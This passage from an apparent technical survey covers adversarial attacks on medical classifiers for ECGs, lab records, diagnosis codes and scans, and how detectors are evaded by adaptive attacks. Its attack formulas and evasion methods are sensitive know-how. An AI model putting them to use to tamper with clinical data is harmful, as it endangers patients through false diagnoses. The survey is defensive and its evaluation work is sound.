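Haemoglobin is the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen, and haematocrit is the share of the blood's volume those cells take up. Haematocrit in per cent is normally about three times haemoglobin in grams per decilitre. In an invented group of patients, haemoglobin averages 14 with a standard deviation of 1, haematocrit averages 42 with a standard deviation of 3, and the correlation ρ between them is 0.95. If the normal range covers two standard deviations on either side of the average, it runs from 12 to 16 for haemoglobin and from 36 to 48 for haematocrit.

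Let *u* and *v* be the number of standard deviations by which a patient's haemoglobin and haematocrit differ from the average. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then

$$M = \frac{u^2 - 2\rho\,uv + v^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

| Record | Haemoglobin | Haematocrit | *u*² + *v*² | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.0 | 42.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both values lowered | 12.5 | 37.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
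| Values moved apart | 15.5 | 37.5 | 4.5 | 90 |

Both altered records pass a range check. A detector that scores each value separately and adds the squares gives both records the same unremarkable score of 4.5. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance also accounts for the correlation between the values. With a threshold of 6.0, which lets 95% of genuine records through, it accepts the record with both values lowered and flags the other. In the flagged record, each decilitre of red cells would contain 41 grams of haemoglobin, compared with 33 in the original, and a laboratory would suspect a faulty measurement.

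A detector that uses the classifier's features could still miss the mismatch. If the classifier relies only on haematocrit, the two altered records produce identical features. The check on linked values therefore has to use the record itself.

Such a check does not stop an attacker who lowers both values together. Because the values are linked, the attacker has roughly one free value instead of two, but the attack still works if changing both together is enough to change the diagnosis.

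### Smooth attacks on heart recordings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a voltage over time. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2020), Han, Hu and colleagues attacked a network that classified single-lead recordings, the kind a smartwatch makes. The data came from a public competition with 8,528 recordings of about 9 to 60 seconds, labelled as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), another rhythm or noise. The network averaged 88% accuracy on unaltered recordings.

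Ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) fooled the network but left the trace with square waves that a heart cannot produce. These appear because PGD shifts neighbouring samples by the same amount when their gradients share a sign, so the trace jumps wherever the sign changes.

Han and colleagues replaced each value of the perturbation θ with a weighted average of its neighbours, using several bell-shaped sets of weights *K<sub>i</sub>*:

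$$x' = x + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \theta * K_i$$

The symbol ∗ stands for the averaging. Each set of weights adds up to one, so the smoothed change at any point cannot exceed the largest value in θ. Smoothing a finished PGD perturbation could cancel much of it, because values that alternate between +10 and −10 average to about zero. The attack therefore smooths at every step and computes the gradient with respect to θ, which leads it towards changes that remain after averaging.

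The smoothed attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. For atrial fibrillation, the attack had to make the network report a normal rhythm, the mistake most likely to leave a patient untreated. For the other labels, any wrong answer counted as a success.

Two specialists then compared 250 altered recordings with their originals. On average, they judged that the two recordings belonged to the same class in 246.5 of the pairs, so the attack had rarely changed the medical meaning. In a separate test, they tried to tell altered recordings from genuine ones in 100 pairs for each attack. They picked out 95% of the ordinary PGD examples but only 62% of the smoothed ones, where guessing would give 50%. Han and colleagues call the smoothed recordings indistinguishable from the originals. This is slightly too strong, because the heart rhythm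 specialist was right 65% of the time, which would rarely happen by luck over 100 pairs, although the other specialist's 59% could be luck.

*ECGadv* (2019) also reports a survey in which most people thought altered traces looked closer to the originals when the attack limited roughness instead of the ordinary distance between the traces. Cardiologists gave every altered trace the same label as its original, but that test used only 12 original recordings.

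One adversarial recording can usually be turned into many more. Han and colleagues made 1,000 new versions of one by adding random noise and smoothing the result, and the network misclassified all of them. The same procedure could produce new adversarial recordings from 87.6% of the examples. Splicing the left half of one version to the right half of another also produced adversarial recordings. Detectors such as Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's, which add weak noise and look for a change in the prediction, may therefore miss such recordings.

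An attacker still has to get the altered signal into the system. Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) reports that the researchers considered this difficult because it would require direct access to the data. In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021), Ono and colleagues instead built a signal generator that injects adversarial heartbeats into the sensor's readings before the software receives them.

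### More robust heart networks

In *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, Wiedeman and Wang (2024) tested ensembles, which average the answers of several networks, on the same competition data. One method trained the networks partly on attacked recordings. A second, decorrelation, penalised networks for learning features that could be predicted from another network's features. A third gave each network a different frequency band. The attacker knew every network in the ensemble. The table shows accuracy under the smoothed attack at increasing strengths. Han and colleagues used a strength of 10.

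| Ensemble | No attack | 10 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8% | 68.9% | 3.3% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Attacked recordings | 83.4% | 79.5% | 59.2% | 36.0% | 17.2% |
| Attacked recordings and decorrelation | 80.1% | 77.4% | 62.4% | 47.7% | 29.0% |
| Decorrelation and frequency bands | 85.6% | 67.1% | 3.9% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Even the ordinary ensemble withstood the weakest attack fairly well, probably because one perturbation had to fool several networks at once, but that protection disappeared at a strength of 50. Training on attacked recordings helped much more and reduced accuracy only slightly on the first data set. On a second data set, with 12 leads and nine diagnoses, it reduced accuracy on unaltered recordings from 80.3% to 58.4%. Han and colleagues' specialists read only recordings altered at a strength of 10, so it is unclear whether they would also have missed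 the stronger attacks.

The last ensemble in the table was almost always wrong under strong attack, but its networks disagreed more when it was wrong, so their disagreement can serve as a warning. Wiedeman and Wang measured how often each ensemble was either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, averaged over all thresholds for "certain". At an attack strength of 50, this ensemble scored 66.4% and the ordinary one 18.6%. Without an attack, they scored 81.1% and 81.7%.

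### Attacks on laboratory results

In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Sun, Tang and colleagues attacked a network that predicts whether a hospital patient will die. They wanted to find the measurements where a small error would do the most harm, so that staff could check those more carefully. Each record had 19 vital signs and laboratory results at 48 time points, or 912 entries. The network's AUC was 0.91.

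Their attack combines Carlini and Wagner's margin *f* with a penalty, weighted by λ, on the total size of the changes:

$$\text{minimise}\quad f(x') + \lambda \sum_i |x'_i - x_i|$$

The penalty pushes most changes to exactly zero. Sun and colleagues wanted few changes because altering many entries at once could make the record describe a patient with a new disease.

The attack changed the prediction from survival to death for more than half of the patients whose survival the network had correctly predicted. It altered about 3% of the entries, or 27 of the 912, and changed no entry by more than 0.15 of its range. Changing a prediction from death to survival was harder. Altering recent measurements was usually most effective.

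Sun and colleagues did not enforce strict limits on plausibility, and some of their 19 measurements are as closely linked as haemoglobin and haematocrit. The acidity of blood (pH) depends on its bicarbonate and carbon dioxide:

$$\mathrm{pH} = 6.1 + \log_{10}\frac{\text{bicarbonate}}{0.03 \times \text{carbon dioxide}}$$

With bicarbonate at 24 mmol/L and carbon dioxide at 40 mmHg, the pH is 7.40. If an attacker raises only carbon dioxide, to 46 mmHg, the equation gives a pH of 7.34, which contradicts the recorded 7.40. In the attacks that changed the prediction from survival to death, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate were the second and third most susceptible measurements, while pH was twelfth. Many altered records may therefore violate the equation, although the rankings don't show which measurements changed together.

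However, a hospital could not simply apply the equation to these records. Sun and colleagues filled in missing values with each patient's average, so many genuine records would fail the check too. The check would have to use results from a single blood sample.

### Attacks on diagnosis codes

A code in a patient's record cannot change slightly, so an attack has to add, remove or replace a whole one. *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019) describes a method for choosing codes across a patient's visits. It combines the gradient with the weights that the target network gives to each part of the history, and keeps the number of changes small. The attack lowered the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.5 to 0.08. This area measures how well a model finds patients with a condition without raising false alarms.

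Counting changes is a crude way to keep a record plausible, because one code can matter far more than another. *MedAttacker* (2021), an attack that works without access to the model's parameters, replaces a code only with another from the same diagnostic category. This rule still allows some implausible substitutions. In *SurvAttack*, Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024) note that type 1 and type 2 diabetes are close together in the coding system but almost never appear in the same patient. Open and closed fractures of the same bone are also close together, although a single fracture cannot be both.

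*SurvAttack* therefore adds a statistical test. It accepts a neighbouring code *s* as a substitute for code *c* only if enough genuine patients with *c* also have *s*:

$$\Pr(s \mid c) > p$$

A trained network then compares the whole record before and after the change, and the attack fails if the two versions are not similar enough. The targeted models rank patients by how long they are likely to survive, so a successful attack could move a less urgent patient ahead of a critical one in the queue for intensive care.

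The co-occurrence rule covers only pairs of codes, so a substitute code could pass it and still conflict with the patient's drugs or test results, unless the comparison of whole records happens to catch the conflict.

### Detection from explanations

Watson and Al Moubayed, in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, looked for attacks in the reasons behind a prediction. They used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs. For input *i* out of *M*, it averages the effect of revealing that input over every set *S* of inputs that the model might already know:

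$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

Suppose a model estimates a 10% risk of death given no information about a patient, 30% given only that creatinine is high, 20% given only that blood pressure is low, and 60% given both. Creatinine adds 20 points if it is added first and 40 if second, so its share is the average, 30 points. Blood pressure adds 10 or 30, so its share is 20. The two shares add up to the whole rise from 10% to 60%.

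An attack that changes only a few codes has to make those codes unusually influential, so the shares should differ from those of a genuine record. Watson and Al Moubayed tested this with the longitudinal attack on two collections of records. The attack cut accuracy from 81% to 43% for a model that predicts death, and from 73% to 44% for one that predicts high blood pressure. A small network that took the SHAP values as input identified altered records with 77% accuracy on the first collection and 81% on the second.

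Despite the paper's title, this network had learned from examples of the same attack. Watson and Al Moubayed also designed detectors that learn only what genuine SHAP values look like, which should work better against new attacks. An accuracy of 77% would also be hard to accept in a hospital. If the detector were equally accurate on genuine and altered records, it would wrongly flag 230 of every 1,000 genuine ones.

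### Detection by rebuilding the record

In *RADAR*, Wang, Tang and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record and then rebuilds it, on genuine laboratory and vital-sign data. It should rebuild genuine records well and altered ones badly. Their detector raises an alarm if the rebuilt record differs too much from the original, if the two lead to different predictions, or if the prediction for the rebuilt record is too uncertain. It caught more than 90% of adversarial records. If each of the three thresholds were set to pass 95% of genuine records, the detector would raise false alarms on 5% to 15% of them, depending on how often the alarms coincide.

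Wang and colleagues also designed a stronger attack, which adds a term meant to make altered records follow the same distribution as genuine ones. The term is a bell-shaped function centred on the altered record, with the same spread in every direction:

$$N(x \mid x', I) \propto \exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x-x'\rVert^2\big)$$

Its value depends only on the distance between the altered record and the original, not on how values vary together in other patients. In the haemoglobin example, on the scale of *u* and *v*, it would give the plausible and the impossible record the same score. A detector that withstands this attack may therefore not have been tested on records with realistic links between their values.

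### Attacks that keep values consistent

He and colleagues used a generative attack to preserve those links. They trained a variational autoencoder, which turns each record into a short list of numbers so that similar lists give similar records. Like Stutz and colleagues, they changed this list and used a decoder to turn it back into a record. The decoder has learned from genuine records which values go together, and it always outputs whole categories rather than fractional codes.

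He and colleagues then counted a success only if the altered record also passed an outlier test based on Mahalanobis distance. They call the result the in-distribution success rate:

$$\text{IDSR} = \text{attack success rate} \times (1-\text{outlier rate})$$

The table compares their attack with FGSM on a standard neural network. None of the six data sets is medical.

| Data | FGSM: success | FGSM: outliers | FGSM: IDSR | Generative: success | Generative: outliers | Generative: IDSR |
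|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 95.8% | 78.2% | 20.8% | 51.0% | 16.5% | 42.6% |
| Phishing websites | 94.6% | 100% | 0% | 98.0% | 17.8% | 80.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 77.0% | 0% | 77.0% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 85.8% |
| Credit risk | 98.7% | 78.0% | 21.7% | 9.4% | 0% | 9.4% |
| Electricity prices | 59.6% | 0% | 59.6% | 80.2% | 3.0% | 77.8% |
| Forest type | 92.4% | 100% | 0% | 88.7% | 36.1% | 56.7% |

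With the same budget, the outlier test flagged every FGSM record in two data sets and none in two others, so a hospital could not assume that such a test would catch ordinary attacks on its own data. The generative attack had the higher IDSR in five of the six cases. It failed on credit risk because 1,000 records were too few to train the autoencoder well, and it rebuilt only 74% of the categories correctly. Small medical data sets might hamper attackers in the same way.

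The IDSR is less informative than it appears, for three reasons. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if successful attacks are as likely to be outliers as failed ones. If half the attacks succeed and half the records are outliers, the formula gives 25%, but the true share could be anything from 0% to 50%. The outlier test also measures distance in the autoencoder's list of numbers, where the generative attack is designed to make only small changes. Finally, as printed, the test compares the plain distance with a threshold meant for the squared distance, so a record would have to lie four to five times further out than usual to count as an outlier.

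A record that passes the test may also describe a different person. On the census data, the generative attack changed an average of 4.7 of the 12 entries. If an attack changed that much of a patient's record, the correct diagnosis might change too, in which case the altered record would not be an adversarial example.

*TabAttackBench* (2025), which compares attacks on many tables, includes breast cancer data, on which every attack produced many outliers. Even Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool, which usually stay close to genuine data, had outlier rates of 67% to 93%. Attacks that ignore the links between values may therefore be hard to hide in medical tables, but this evidence comes from a single data set.

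### Less room than in an image

Smoothing an attack weakens it very little. At a strength of 10, Wiedeman and Wang's ordinary ensemble correctly classified 66.8% of recordings under PGD and 68.9% under the smoothed attack. On 12-lead recordings, the smoothed attack did slightly more damage than PGD at the lowest strength. A heart recording has enough samples that an attacker can avoid jagged changes and still find smooth ones that fool the classifier.

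Small changes have far fewer chances to add up in patient records than in images. Sun and colleagues' records had 912 entries, while a typical medical image has 150,528 input values. Their attack changed some entries by up to 15% of their range, whereas one grey level in an image is 0.4% of the range. The difference is this large partly because they chose to alter as few entries as possible.

Altered records nevertheless seem harder to detect than altered images. Watson and Al Moubayed also tested their method on chest X-rays, where a detector trained on attacked images was right every time, though the paper's summary gives 88%. Both figures exceed the 77% and 81% for records. An attack on an image changes how thousands of pixels influence the classifier, while an attack on a record may change only a few codes, all valid. The attacks and classifiers also differed, so the type of data may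 not be the only cause.

Most of the evidence on patient records comes from MIMIC-III, a database from the intensive care units of a single Boston hospital. Sun and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Watson and Al Moubayed all used it. Only Watson and Al Moubayed added a second collection of records, with 62 measurements per patient.

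## Whether a detector can withstand an attacker who knows about it

An anomaly detector gives each input a score, and most of these scores change smoothly as the input changes. An attacker who can compute the gradient of the diagnosis can therefore usually compute the gradient of the detector's score too, and use both in one attack:

$$\text{minimise}\quad L(x',t) + \lambda\,\max\big(D(x')-\tau,\;0\big)$$

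Here *L* is the loss for the wrong diagnosis *t*, *D* is the detector's score, τ is the threshold for an alarm, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term falls to zero once the image passes the detector, leaving only *L* to reduce. If the score has no useful gradient, the attacker can try replacing it with a simpler formula that behaves similarly, or imitate genuine images that the detector accepts.

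Adaptive evaluation means testing a detector against attackers who know about it. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, trace this practice to a rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

### Ten detectors, all evaded

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner attacked ten recently published detectors and evaded them all. Five gave no extra protection, three forced the attacker to make slightly larger changes, and two helped only on simple images.

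Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. For example, Metzen and colleagues' detector, which reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of FGSM examples. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the examples from their own stronger attack, with false alarms on 28% of genuine images. When they added the detector to the attack's objective, the attack evaded it completely. The average change to the image grew by about a third but was still invisible.

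Kernel density did somewhat better on handwritten digits, where the attacker had to nearly double the size of the change, and people could begin to notice it. The method failed on CIFAR-10 photographs even without an adaptive attack, because 80% of the adversarial examples had a higher density than the original images.

A poorly designed adaptive attack can make a detector look more robust than it is. When Carlini and Wagner first tried to evade the dropout detector, it still caught 60% of their attacks. Their objective was poorly chosen because the dropout score depends on probabilities, which are hard to balance against an attack's other terms. After changing the objective, they evaded the detector.

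### Imitating genuine logits

Hosseini and colleagues attacked a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks whether the logits move towards a different label. Its designers had reported that it caught 99% of attacks on CIFAR-10, with false alarms on 1% of genuine images. They had also suggested that an attacker who knew about the detector might make the wrong label stay stable under noise. When Hosseini and colleagues tried this, the detector still caught 49% of attacks at one noise level, with false alarms on 5% of genuine images.

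They then tried to make an altered image's logits match those of genuine images, both with and without noise:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \alpha\,\lVert l(x')-h_t\rVert + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert l(x'+\delta)-h'_t\rVert$$

In this formula, *l* is the list of logits, δ is random noise and α balances the two terms. The target *h<sub>t</sub>* is the average list of logits for genuine images with label *t*, and *h′<sub>t</sub>* is the same average after adding noise. At a 5% false alarm rate, the detector now caught at most 2.2% of attacks, so it flagged altered images less often than genuine ones. The attack still changed the label more than 99% of the time.

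A new detector trained on these imitations caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% of attacks aimed at the new detector. After 25 rounds of attack and retraining, the final detector caught 2.9% of new adaptive attacks. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the statistics of logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. That conclusion is broad for a test of one network and one collection of small photographs, but the results do show that retraining on known attacks may not protect against new ones.

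### Five medical defences

Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, rebuilt five published medical defences, none designed with an informed attacker in mind. They first repeated the original tests, then ran adaptive attacks with the same limit on pixel changes. The table shows accuracy, which for the two detectors also reflects whether they flagged the altered images. "Robust training" means including adversarial examples in the classifier's training data.

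| Defence | Images | No attack | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian feature detector | Chest X-ray | 95.2% | 90.4% | 4.0% |
| Gaussian detector for each diagnosis, with robust training | Chest X-ray | 79.5% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
| Gaussian detector for each diagnosis, with robust training | Retinal scan | 99.0% | 52.1% | 14.1% |
| Several networks averaged, with robust training | Lung CT | 84.7% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
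| Network that removes noise | Chest X-ray | 85.5% | 43.2% | 3.0% |
| Extra layers that limit the effect of perturbations | Chest X-ray | 84.6% | 50.0% | 22.9% |

The first detector works much like Mahalanobis distance. An attack using only a simplified version of its formula lowered the detector's AUC from 96.9% to 0%.

The detector with robust training kept 14% to 19% accuracy under adaptive attack, compared with 4% for the simpler one. Robust training may not explain the difference, because the averaged networks also used it and their accuracy fell to zero, while the defence that kept the most accuracy, 22.9%, did not use it. Levy and colleagues think the two more resistant defences kept more accuracy because their gradients were harder to compute. If so, a better attack might lower their accuracy further.

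Levy and colleagues defeated the noise-removing network using substitutes, even though the model's parameters were hidden. They had to use different network designs for two of the other defences, the averaged networks and the extra layers, so those results may not apply exactly to the originals.

Keeping the detector's parameters secret may not help much either. Borji's adaptive attack on a Mahalanobis detector cut detection from 100% to 0%, and did the same to a second detector fitted to separate data. The attacked images had large, visible changes, unlike an altered X-ray that looks normal, but the attack hid their features in much the same way as Yao and colleagues' feature constraint.

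### Tramèr's reduction

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that works against every attack up to size ε can be turned into a classifier that works against every attack up to size ε/2. The two tasks are therefore closely linked, although researchers have often turned to detection because it seems easier than classifying altered images correctly.

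The proof treats the classifier and detector as one program that either gives a diagnosis or rejects the image. The program is robust on a genuine image *x* if it diagnoses *x* correctly and if, for every altered version within ε, it either rejects the image or still gives the correct diagnosis. The new classifier has to diagnose an altered image *x̂* that is within ε/2 of *x*. It works as follows:

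- If the program accepts *x̂*, the classifier uses the program's diagnosis.
- If the program rejects *x̂*, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of *x̂* for one that the program accepts, and uses the diagnosis for that image.

The search always succeeds, because *x* itself is within ε/2 of *x̂* and the program accepts it. The search may find a different image *x′* first, but that image cannot be far from *x*:

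$$d(x,x') \;\le\; d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \;\le\; \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} \;=\; \varepsilon$$

The program is robust up to ε and has accepted *x′*, so its diagnosis for *x′* must be correct. A detector robust to changes of two grey levels would therefore give a classifier robust to changes of one.

Nobody could run this classifier in practice. If each of an image's 150,528 values can stay the same or move one grey level up or down, the number of images to search has about 72,000 digits. The classifier still matters because it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr cites evidence that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. On CIFAR-10, for example, robust training can produce a network that resists attacks on all its training images but performs much worse on new ones. A detector with near-perfect results against every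 attack would therefore imply a major advance in robust classification.

Tramèr used this to check 14 published detectors. For each one, he added up the rates of missed attacks, false alarms and ordinary classification errors, and subtracted the total from 100%. The result is the minimum accuracy of the classifier that the detector would imply. He compared it with the accuracy of the best robust classifier known at the time, under attacks of half the size. Four of the results are below.

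| Detector | Images | Implied accuracy | Best known classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (LID) | Handwritten digits | at least 99% | 72% |
| Lee and colleagues (Mahalanobis) | CIFAR-10 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Noise test attacked by Hosseini and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | at least 66% | 79% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was better than any that existed. This is most likely because most of the papers presented results from a few fixed attacks as if they covered all attacks. The noise test was one of the other two detectors, but an adaptive attack still defeated it, so a plausible figure doesn't prove that a detector works.

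### What the reduction leaves open

The reduction does not prove that any particular detector fails. Someone might find a way to make classifiers more robust with large amounts of computing power, which would make the implied accuracies less surprising. Detection may also be easier than classification by the factor of two in the theorem. The best defences with mathematical guarantees fit that pattern. On CIFAR-10, a classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against changes of up to four grey levels, while a detector had 37% against changes of up to eight.

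A factor of two would not help medical classifiers much, since attacks on them often succeed with changes of one grey level or less. The theorem also does not apply to the usual measure of distance for adversarial patches, the number of neighbouring pixels covered, because that measure does not obey the inequality used in the proof. Detectors that examine many images together are also excluded, because the theorem covers only decisions about single images.

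### A noise test for medical images

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's 2026 noise test works much like the one that Hosseini and colleagues defeated. It adds noise to the image eight separate times and takes the median change in the prediction. The alarm threshold is twice the standard deviation of the change that noise causes in genuine images:

$$\theta = 2\,\mathrm{std}(t)$$

Here *t* is the list of those changes. The noise had a typical size of 0.03, while the perturbations were mostly 0.01 or smaller.

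On average across three classifiers, the test caught 94.8% of attacks and raised false alarms on 3.0% of genuine images. The detection rate ranged from 81.7% for FGSM on one retinal classifier to 99.8% for DeepFool on one brain MRI classifier. The researchers appear to have chosen the noise strength using the same test images, which may have made these figures slightly too high.

The averages exclude attacks that failed to change the diagnosis. For one chest X-ray classifier, the average detection rate was 99.1% with failed attacks excluded. In a separate test that included them, it was 93.8% for images the classifier had originally diagnosed correctly and 86.1% for the full test set. Excluding failed attacks is reasonable if the aim is to prevent wrong diagnoses, but a hospital that wants to know whether someone is tampering with its scans would also want to detect failed attacks.

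A more serious problem is that the paper lists "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among the method's strengths without trying one. It argues that an attack that survives the noise would be hard to make because noise destroys information. Hosseini and colleagues made such an attack by including the noise in the objective. They tested it on CIFAR-10, so it is not certain to work against these medical classifiers. However, medical images have more pixels to alter and features that are easier to move, which should help the attacker.

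The attacks in the 2026 study were also easy for this detector to catch, because the iterative ones stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed. This left the altered images just past the boundary, where a little noise can push them back. A longer attack might evade the detector even without taking the noise into account. Suppose it reaches a score of 12 for the wrong diagnosis and the noise halves that to 6. The probability falls only from 99.999% to 99.8%, so a detector based on probabilities would register little change. Strong enough noise might still undo the attack, so this needs testing.

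Tramèr's check gives another reason for doubt. One of the chest X-ray classifiers misclassified 6% of unaltered images. The detector missed 0.7% of PGD attacks and wrongly flagged 2.9% of genuine images. If it did as well against every attack of that size, the reduction would give a classifier with at least 90.4% accuracy under every attack half as large, which would be remarkable for a network with no robust training.

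### Attackers with ordinary tools

A detector can be useful even if an expert can evade it. The noise test needs no extra training and works with an existing classifier, which it runs only a few more times per image. Someone who alters a scan with a standard attack, perhaps to support an insurance claim, may know nothing about detectors. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's results suggest that the test would catch most such attempts, at least if the attack stops once the diagnosis changes.

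This protection may not last, because adaptive attacks become standard tools once researchers publish them, and an attacker may be able to guess the type of detector. Levy and colleagues point out that an attacker can buy a medical AI product and extract its neural network. They recommend securing the hospital's network and digitally signing scans instead of relying on detectors.

A detector can also give attackers a new target. If an alarm blocks the diagnosis or sends the scan for manual review, an attacker could alter genuine scans to set off alarms and overwhelm the staff who check them.

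### Training detectors on attacked data

Some researchers train detectors to resist attacks from the start. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, trained a network on genuine images and on a separate set of outliers, which are images unlike the genuine ones. For an outlier *x*, the training loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\,U\big) + \beta\,\max_{\delta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

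KL measures how much two lists of probabilities differ, and *U* gives every label the same probability. The first term therefore trains the network to spread its probability evenly across the labels when it sees an outlier. The second term, weighted by β, trains it to keep its probabilities nearly unchanged under the worst small change δ that the attack can find. The loss for genuine images has a similar second term, but its first term rewards the correct label.

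The table shows how well two detectors separated CIFAR-10 photographs from those in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different categories. The figures are AUCs. The attacker could change each pixel by up to eight grey levels.

| Images attacked | Trained on unaltered outliers | HALO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 83.4% |
| Genuine images, to look like outliers | 0.4% | 66.9% |
| Outliers, to look genuine | 0.2% | 67.5% |
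| Both | 0.0% | 48.9% |

HALO was much harder to fool, but it was less accurate without an attack and no better than guessing when both groups were attacked. It did better when the outliers were less like the genuine images. With photographs of house numbers as outliers, its AUC was 94.6% without an attack and 61.9% when both groups were attacked. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) reports an AUC 7.5 percentage points higher than an earlier robust detector's on CIFAR-10, averaged over tests with and without attacks.

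Both methods are meant to accept a genuine image even if an attacker has altered it, and to flag only true outliers. In a hospital, such a detector could stop an attacker from passing off a knee X-ray as a chest X-ray. But it would accept a chest X-ray altered to cause a wrong diagnosis, so the classifier itself would have to resist that attack. Neither study tested medical images.

### Testing a batch of images

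Another approach is to test many images at once. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) compare a batch of incoming images with a reference set of genuine ones. Their test combines a measure of how widely the features are spread across the batch with a measure of how each image's features respond to noise. They set the threshold so that about 5% of entirely genuine batches cause a false alarm.

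On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to four grey levels, the test detected every batch of ten images altered with PGD. Against an adaptive attack, it still detected 81.8% of batches of ten, 99.8% of batches of 20 and all larger batches. This is the best result against an adaptive attack among the detectors discussed here, although Zhou and colleagues designed the attack themselves. When they tested each measurement separately against its own adaptive attack, the detection rates for batches of ten were only 18.6% and 38.8%. Evading both at once may be much harder, or the attack on the combined test may have had a poor objective, like Carlini and Wagner's first attempt against dropout.

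In those tests, every image in the batch was altered. In another test, with batches of 50 and an ordinary attack, the detection rate fell to 90.0% when 40% of the images were altered and to 35.0% when 20% were. If one scan in 1,000 is altered, about 95% of batches of 50 contain no altered scan, and nearly all the rest contain just one. The method is therefore better suited to detecting a break-in that affects many scans than to detecting a single fraudulent scan. It also responds to harmless changes in the data, so it could raise an alarm when a hospital installs a new scanner.

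### When attacks are rare

Even a detector that works as reported can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a hospital checks 100,000 scans, 100 of them altered, using a detector that matches Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's average results.

| | Number of scans | Alarms | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Genuine | 99,900 | 2,997 | 96,903 |

There are about 32 false alarms for every true one. The chance that a flagged scan has really been altered is

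$$\frac{0.948\times 0.001}{0.948\times 0.001 + 0.030\times 0.999} \approx 3.1\%$$

If only one scan in 10,000 is altered, the detector raises more than 300 false alarms for each true one. Catching more attacks would hardly help, because at the original attack rate a detector that caught every attack would still raise 30 false alarms for each true one.

To have one false alarm per true alarm, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.095%. A developer would need about 3,000 genuine scans without a false alarm to show that the rate is probably below 0.1%. This follows from a rule of thumb that if a detector raises no false alarms on *n* genuine scans, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. The chest X-ray test set in the noise study had only 624 images, including those with pneumonia.

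A second, independent test could help. If it had the same error rates and checked only the flagged scans, about 90 false alarms and 90 true ones would remain. In practice, the gain would probably be smaller, because both tests might flag the same unusual but genuine scan.

Adaptive attacks make the ratio of false alarms to true ones far worse. If the detector caught only 2.2% of attacks and flagged 5% of genuine scans, as in Hosseini and colleagues' test, it would raise about 2,300 false alarms for every true one.

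### A checklist for reading detection papers

Some of these questions build on advice from Carlini and Wagner, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* summarises.

- Did the researchers attack their own detector, with its score or a close substitute in the attack's objective? If not, the results apply only to attackers who ignore it.
- Did they try more than one objective, and did detection fail once they allowed very large changes? Tramèr describes a digit detector that seemed to withstand changes larger than the average distance to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that much freedom could simply replace one digit with another, so the test attack must have been too weak.
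- Did the attacks stop at the first wrong answer, or continue? A detector may catch one kind and miss the other.
- Does the paper give detection and false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold? An AUC alone doesn't tell a hospital how many scans its staff would have to check.
- Did the researchers set the threshold using images that they had not used to build the detector? Borji found that one detector seemed to resist an adaptive attack only because its real false-alarm rate was 77%, far above the intended 5%.
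- How does the paper count failed attacks and images that the classifier had already got wrong?
- Does the detector work on several kinds of data? One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested worked on handwritten digits mainly because the borders of genuine images are almost always black. It could not distinguish altered CIFAR-10 photographs from genuine ones.
- What classifier would the results imply under Tramèr's reduction, and would it be much better than any that exists?
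- How many false alarms would there be for each true one at a realistic rate of attack?

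## Protecting clinical systems without relying on detection

To change a diagnosis by altering a scan, an attacker has to reach the scan before the classifier processes it. They also need the classifier, or a good substitute, to compute the change. Hospitals can make both harder to access, and they can check that each scan hasn't been altered since the scanner produced it. Developers can also train classifiers to be less sensitive to small changes.

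### Reaching the scan

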